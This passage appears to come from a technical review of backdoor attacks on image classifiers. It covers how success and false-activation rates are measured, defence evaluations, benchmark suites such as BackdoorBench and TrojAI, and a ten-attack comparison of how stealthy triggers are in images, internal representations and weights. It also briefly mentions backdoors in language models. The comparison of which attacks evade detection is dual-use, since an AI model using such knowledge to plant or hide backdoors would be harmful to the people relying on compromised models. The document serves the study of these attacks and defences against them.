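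Papers use different names for this rate. *CASSOCK* calls it the false positive rate, *T-Backdoor* the false trigger rate, and *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* the class collateral damage rate. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) calls it the suspicion rate and uses "false positive rate" for a different error, in which an object that resembles the trigger activates the backdoor on the source class. It describes the suspicion rate as more important, because the attack could be discovered if the system identified an innocent person with the trigger as the target.

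In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a source-specific trigger redirected 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. Even a low rate for other classes can produce many false activations, because those classes usually contain many more images in total. Suppose the same rates applied to a dataset with ten equal classes, one of them the source and one the target. For every 100 triggered images in each class, the model would redirect 97 from the source class and about 97 from the other eight classes combined, so about half of the activations would be false.

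An average can also hide which classes are affected. If the trigger redirected 97% of the images in one other class and none in the remaining seven, the average would still be about 12%. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* therefore tested the eight classes separately, with 1,000 images each. In many of its classifiers, the trigger redirected a large share of images from some non-source classes. The paper attributes this to those classes' resemblance to the source class.

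For the three triggers in *T-Backdoor*, the ASR was 79% to 84%. By that measure alone the attack would probably seem fairly successful, but the false-activation rate was 27% to 41%. The paper concludes that the training method needs more work before it can produce strong source-specific backdoors.

### What do papers on defences actually report?

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. It is a different paper from the *SoK* on trigger designs. Because it covers defences, it doesn't show how often papers that propose attacks use the same controls.

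| What the papers reported or tested | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | about 65% | about 80% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | about 55% | about 67% |

A tool that only decides whether a model has a backdoor can reasonably report its detection accuracy instead of an ASR. But an evaluation of a defence that changes the model should include both ASR and clean accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues applied one such defence to their CIFAR-10 backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 35.2%, although the defence would have looked almost completely successful from the ASR alone, which fell from 96.4% to 7.3%.

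The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Abad and colleagues add that many papers don't report the ASR measured without the defence, so readers can't tell whether the defence stopped the attack or the attack never worked.

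They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. In one, they repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but ASR varied a lot for more than half. They recommend repeating experiments and reporting a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation.

They also recommend applying each defence to a model with no backdoor, which most papers don't discuss. In their CIFAR-100 tests without poisoned data, average clean accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the defence applied. A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor needs to know how much the defence would reduce its accuracy if it doesn't.

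Even together, these measurements test only the trigger that the researcher knows about, so a low ASR for that trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found other patterns that still produced the target label more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance level.

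## What do the standard benchmarks show?

Many of the success rates given so far come from a few small image datasets. A dataset supplies only images and labels, so the researcher must choose the attack, the network and the training settings. A benchmark suite adds code for attacks and defences, fixed settings and a scoring method. Two papers that report "results on CIFAR-10" may share only the images unless both used the same suite, in which case they usually share a training procedure too.

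### Six common datasets

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of networks trained without a backdoor. The MNIST figure comes from Gu and colleagues, and the Imagenette figure from a ResNet18 trained by Tajalli and colleagues. The ranges cover four kinds of network trained by Wu and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the images show | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Clean networks' accuracy |
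|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 92–97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants and objects | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 66–85% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Usually resized to 32 × 32 | 43 | 39,209 | 98–99% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 45–77% |
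| Imagenette | Ten easy classes from ImageNet | Resized to 80 × 80 here | 10 | About 9,500 | 88% |

Researchers sometimes enlarge the images before training, which adds no detail. The *SoK* on trigger designs, for example, enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 × 128 pixels and Tiny ImageNet images to 224 × 224.

Each dataset suits some questions better than others:

- MNIST is cheap to use, so researchers can run many attacks on it. Its plain backgrounds make it a poor guide to triggers that have to compete with texture.
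- CIFAR-10 contains real photographs, and researchers can compare their results with a large body of earlier work. The images show little detail, and ten classes are few.
- CIFAR-100 can show what happens with more classes, though each class has only a tenth as many images as in CIFAR-10.
- GTSRB represents a task that someone might really want to attack. Each image shows one sign cropped from its surroundings, so it doesn't test whether a system can find the sign in a street scene.
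- Tiny ImageNet has the most classes of the six. Many networks make so many mistakes on it that an all-to-all attack can't succeed very often.
- Imagenette has larger images without more classes. Its training set is so small that a low poisoning rate leaves very few poisoned images.

All six are far smaller than the full ImageNet dataset, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

### TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and TrojAI

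TrojanZoo, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, is the suite most similar to BackdoorBench. By Wu and colleagues' count, it includes 8 attacks and 14 defences. Its experiments cover trigger size and transparency, data complexity, and whether a backdoor carries over when someone adapts the model to another task. They also cover trade-offs in defences, such as how much usefulness a model loses for protection.

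BackdoorBench grew from 16 attacks and 27 defences in the version Wu and colleagues described in January 2024 to 20 attacks and 32 defences by July. Users can download the poisoned data and trained models as well as the code, so they can check a published result or test a new defence on the same backdoor.

The suite's 11,492 published results cover only some of these methods. They come from 12 attacks and 16 defences, tested at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) on four datasets and four networks. About a quarter of the 15,360 combinations are missing, some because they are impossible, such as a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate.

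TrojAI, the programme run by IARPA and NIST, tests how well detectors can tell whether a model has a backdoor. In the other two suites, the experimenter knows the trigger and measures how often it works, whereas a TrojAI detector has to judge a model without knowing the trigger or whether there is one. Each model therefore counts as a single test case, however many images it can classify. If a detector judges 90 of 100 models correctly, the statistical uncertainty in its accuracy is about 6 percentage points either way.

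The test set must also contain clean models, because a detector that flagged every model would find every backdoor. The *SoK* on defences tested three published detectors on ten poisoned models in a small experiment. The detectors caught successful BadNets backdoors but missed successful *Narcissus* ones. The experiment included no clean models, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

### What BackdoorBench found

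In Wu and colleagues' results at a 5% poisoning rate, most defences easily removed BadNets, but Blended, which also dates from 2017, survived many of them on all four datasets. BadNets alone is therefore an easy test for a new defence. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images.

More poisoned data didn't always help the attacker once the victim used a defence. When the victim trained the finished model a little more on a small set of clean images, attack success rose with the poisoning rate up to a point and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain this with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, so further training on them barely changed its weights. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and the further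 training changed its weights much more.

This example may not represent high poisoning rates in general. At 10%, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 alters every image in the target class, which could explain most of the drop to 92%. An attack that changes labels would still leave thousands of unaltered images in that class.

Wu and colleagues also found that Blended worked about equally well on all the networks they compared, while WaNet, BppAttack and a sample-specific trigger generally did worse on VGG19. VGG19 is an older design without residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

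To find out why, they looked for neurons that respond mainly to the trigger:

1. Give the network equal numbers of clean and triggered images.
2. For each neuron, pick the k images that activate it most strongly.
3. Calculate the share of those images that contain the trigger.
4. Take the highest share among the neurons in each layer as that layer's score.

A score of 1 means that at least one neuron's strongest responses were all to triggered images. Networks in which an attack worked better also had higher scores across their layers. On VGG19, the scores varied widely and were sometimes low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections amplify the trigger's effect as it passes through the network. This is plausible, but the networks differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include the same network with and without residual connections.

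### Ten attacks under one procedure

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on four datasets in October 2026. Five of the attacks have already appeared: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, BppAttack and *Narcissus*. The other five are less familiar:

- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, so that the network represents triggered images more like ordinary ones.
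- Grond is a clean-label attack that also controls training. It limits any channel (the output of one filter in the network) that becomes too sensitive, which spreads the backdoor more widely.
- DFST uses a filter that changes the style of the whole image.
- DFBA edits the weights of a finished model and needs no training data. It puts the backdoor in a single channel of each layer.

All the attacks had one target label. The table gives their success rates on a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, first with 5% of the training set poisoned and then with 0.3%. But WaNet and BppAttack used 2% instead of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, because their faint triggers are hard to learn from few poisoned images. *Narcissus* and Grond used 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet instead of 5%, because clean-label attacks can't poison much more of those datasets.

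| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.97% / 94.0% | 100% / 86.7% |
| Blended | 99.8% / 94.8% | 99.7% / 88.6% | 99.4% / 84.2% | 98.9% / 73.5% |
| WaNet | 98.5% / 95.3% | 99.8% / 91.7% | 99.9% / 87.9% | 97.2% / 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% / 69.5% | 99.9% / 88.0% | 98.4% / 4.7% | 73.6% / 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% / 92.2% | 66.7% / 3.0% | 41.6% / 0.3% | 20.2% / 0.6% |
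| Adap-Blend | 53.9% / 87.9% | 90.6% / 82.0% | 96.4% / 81.6% | 94.9% / 54.4% |
| *Narcissus* | 100% / 98.9% | 70.9% / 33.1% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 86.1% / 13.6% |
| Grond | 92.9% / 76.6% | 58.7% / 43.5% | 76.3% / 74.3% | 60.2% / 1.8% |
| DFST | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.5% / 99.7% |
| DFBA (no poisoned data) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets hardly ever failed. At 0.3%, nearly every attack was at its weakest, or close to it, on Imagenette. Larger images may be part of the reason, but so may the smaller number of poisoned images. A rate of 0.3% means 150 images on CIFAR-10 and only about 28 on Imagenette, so Blended's drop from 94.8% on the first to 73.5% on the second doesn't isolate the effect of image size. The number of poisoned images can't explain everything, though, because 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet is 300 images, and both BadNets and Blended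 still did worse there than on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch succeeded three times as often at a 0.3% poisoning rate as at 5%. On the other three datasets, it failed almost completely at the lower rate. An attacker who had tuned the attack on CIFAR-10 would have chosen the wrong rate for the other three.

The study also helps explain why *Narcissus* worked very well on CIFAR-10 in Zeng and colleagues' tests but almost never in Yang and colleagues', which used a weaker trigger and fewer images. Tajalli and colleagues measured a 98.9% success rate with 150 poisoned images and the same trigger strengths as Zeng and colleagues. This suggests that the attack works at its original settings but is much less effective with a weaker trigger and fewer images.

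On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the clean model's for every attack. WaNet caused the largest losses, lowering accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100 at the higher rate and from 87.7% to 79.1% on Imagenette at the lower rate.

### Three places to look for traces

Tajalli and colleagues also measured the traces that each attack leaves in three places.

One is the image itself, where they used measures such as ℓ2, ℓ∞ and SSIM.

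Another is the network's internal representation of the image, just before the final layer. If triggered images form their own cluster there, a defender may be able to separate them from clean ones. The silhouette score measures this. For each image, let a be its average distance from the other images in its own group, clean or poisoned, and let b be its average distance from the images in the other group. The score is the average of

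(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means two tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets scored 0.355 and Adap-Patch scored 0.05, although both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This score can mislead when the poisoned images split into several clusters. WaNet's do, because triggered cats and triggered lorries stay apart from each other. The silhouette score treats them as one loose group even if each cluster overlaps with the clean images of the target class. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a measure that takes one source class at a time:

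overlap = (spread of the target class + spread of the triggered images) / (distance between their centres)

The spread of a group is the average distance of its points from its centre. If two groups each have a spread of 2 and their centres are 8 apart, the overlap is 0.5. If the centres are only 2 apart, the overlap is 2, and the triggered images are much harder to separate.

The third place is the weights. A few channels may do most of the work of the backdoor, in which case a defender could look for them and remove them. One measure uses the weights to put an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. Another measures how much a channel's output changes when someone adds the trigger to an image. A channel can score high on one and low on the other, so Tajalli and colleagues combine them:

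combined score = (response to the trigger in the backdoored model / response in a clean model) × amplification limit

Dividing by the clean model's response accounts for the effect that a large change to the image has on any network. Averaging the score over the channels of the last convolutional layer can hide a very concentrated backdoor. On CIFAR-10, DFBA's strongest channel response was 413, compared with 3.9 for BadNets. But DFBA's combined score was only 10.2, compared with 16.2 for BadNets, because one extreme channel has little effect on an average over hundreds.

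### No attack was small in all three

To compare measurements on different scales, Tajalli and colleagues converted each one to a rank within its dataset, from 0 for the smallest trace to 1 for the largest. The table shows each attack's average rank.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Internal representation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
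| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| *Narcissus* | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack changed the image least but left large traces inside the network. Adap-Patch blended in best inside the network, but its patches changed the image more than most triggers did. Grond came closest to leaving only small traces everywhere, though it changed the image only slightly less than average. The *SoK* on defences, citing earlier work, calls Grond stealthy everywhere, which seems too generous given these figures.

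An attack's traces in one place didn't predict its traces in another very well. Attacks tended to rank similarly on measures of the same kind, and the average rank correlation was 0.50 higher within a kind than between kinds. Tajalli and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole attacks and got a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.62 for this gap, so it is unlikely to depend on one or two unusual attacks. Their suggestion that attackers who make the trigger fainter end up with a more concentrated backdoor has weaker support. The correlation between traces in the image and in the weights was −0.24, but its interval of −0.41 to 0.07 includes zero.

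The table doesn't rank the attacks from best to worst. Grond's attacker controls the training run, while the BadNets attacker only contributes data, so Grond's attacker had more opportunity to hide the attack. The ranks also depend on which ten attacks the study included. Adding three attacks with very faint triggers would raise most of the image scores, even though the original ten would be unchanged.

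Some of the underlying measurements are unstable too. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with different random seeds, the amplification limit varied by about 17%, and the attacks' ranking under one seed barely predicted their ranking under another. Their ranking by the combined score was the same every time.

An ordinary victim also can't make most of these measurements, because they require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples. Only the amplification limit can be computed from the model's weights alone. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may miss a backdoor even if it leaves a large trace.

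### Why a failed attack can look stealthy

If the network never learned the backdoor, it represents a cat image containing the trigger much as it represents any other cat image, and no channel responds strongly to the trigger. Low scores for traces inside the network can therefore mean either that the attacker hid the backdoor well or that there isn't one.

On Imagenette, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate, and its strongest channel response was 59.2. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the response fell to 0.39, but this does not show that the attack can be both stealthy and effective, because its success rate had also fallen, to 1.0%.

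A partly learned backdoor has a similar effect. Five runs of WaNet on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed had success rates from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two weaker runs had combined scores for the weights of 5.5 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 for the others. Publishing only one of the weaker runs would make the backdoor seem stealthier than it usually is.

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks had distorted their main result. They removed 25 of the 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate because their success rates were below 80%. BppAttack still left the smallest traces in the image, Adap-Patch in the internal representation, and Grond in the weights. But Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination left, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

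They therefore trained 14 more models with each of those two attacks, using three different target classes. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on all 15 Grond models and on 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models. Every Adap-Patch model had a lower silhouette score than any of 28 comparison models, and every Grond model had a lower combined score for the weights. A lucky run is therefore very unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 results. However, the comparison models covered only BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack, and two other measures separated the groups less clearly.

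Success and stealth also conflict more inside the network than in the image. BppAttack and DFBA achieved success rates close to 100% with small changes to the image. The smallest traces inside the network came with lower success rates, such as 76.6% and 92.9% for Grond on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants a nearly perfect success rate may therefore have to accept larger traces in the network.

### Do the results carry over to other networks?

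Tajalli and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with another convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT-Small), using a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
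| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| *Narcissus* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Clean model's accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% | 80.6% |

BadNets, Blended and *Narcissus* worked on all three networks. WaNet and BppAttack failed on the transformer, and BppAttack was also much weaker on VGG16. Both attacks make very small changes to the image, and a result on ResNet18 is weak evidence of whether another network can learn them.

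The ViT-Small results are not good evidence that transformers in general resist faint triggers. Without a backdoor, ViT-Small was only 80.6% accurate, 14 points below ResNet18, so it had also learned the ordinary task less well. A larger vision transformer in BackdoorBench reached 96.6% on the same dataset. Grond's trigger, which is also fairly faint, worked better on ViT-Small than on either convolutional network.

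The attacks' internal traces carried over only partly from ResNet18 to other architectures. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by how well their triggered images blended in. Roughly 86% of attack pairs were in the same order on VGG16 as on ResNet18, but only about 68% on ViT-Small, where chance would give 50%. They couldn't compare the transformer's weights at all, because their measures require convolutional channels.

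### Do they carry over to larger datasets?

The *SoK* on defences tested five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet dataset, using four networks, including a vision transformer. Its results also bear on how well attacks scale. On ImageNet, several defences left models with a high attack success rate, which means that the attacks had implanted backdoors.

Clean-label attacks are harder to scale to datasets with many classes because they typically alter only images from the target class. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so *Narcissus* couldn't reach the study's lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, even by altering every image in the target class. In 2026, the checkerboard attack had a milder version of this problem on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An attack that changes labels can use images from every class, as Schneider and colleagues' universal backdoors did on ImageNet.

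A simpler dataset isn't always easier to attack. *Narcissus* had a low success rate on MNIST, and so did AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial pattern. Results on MNIST can therefore underestimate how well an attack works on photographs.

Defences carried over even less reliably, both to ImageNet and from it. Only Metasift protected the ImageNet models well, keeping attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, the models it produced had an average clean accuracy of only 9% to 13%. Most of the other defences either left the backdoor in the ImageNet models or made the models useless, and some didn't finish within ten hours. The *SoK* used each defence's default settings on every dataset, so tuning might improve these results.

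Computing demands help explain why researchers keep using small datasets. The 2,798 successful runs in that study took more than 170 days of computing time, and some of the ImageNet runs needed over 300 GB of memory. Training enough models to measure the variation between runs would multiply the computing time.

Much larger models remain mostly outside these suites. Wu and colleagues list language models, image generators and models that combine text with images as future additions to BackdoorBench. The clearest evidence at that scale is still Souly and colleagues' experiment on language models, which suggests that larger models aren't automatically safer. However, its trigger was a fixed phrase, which is closer to a BadNets patch than to a faint warp or a change of colour depth.
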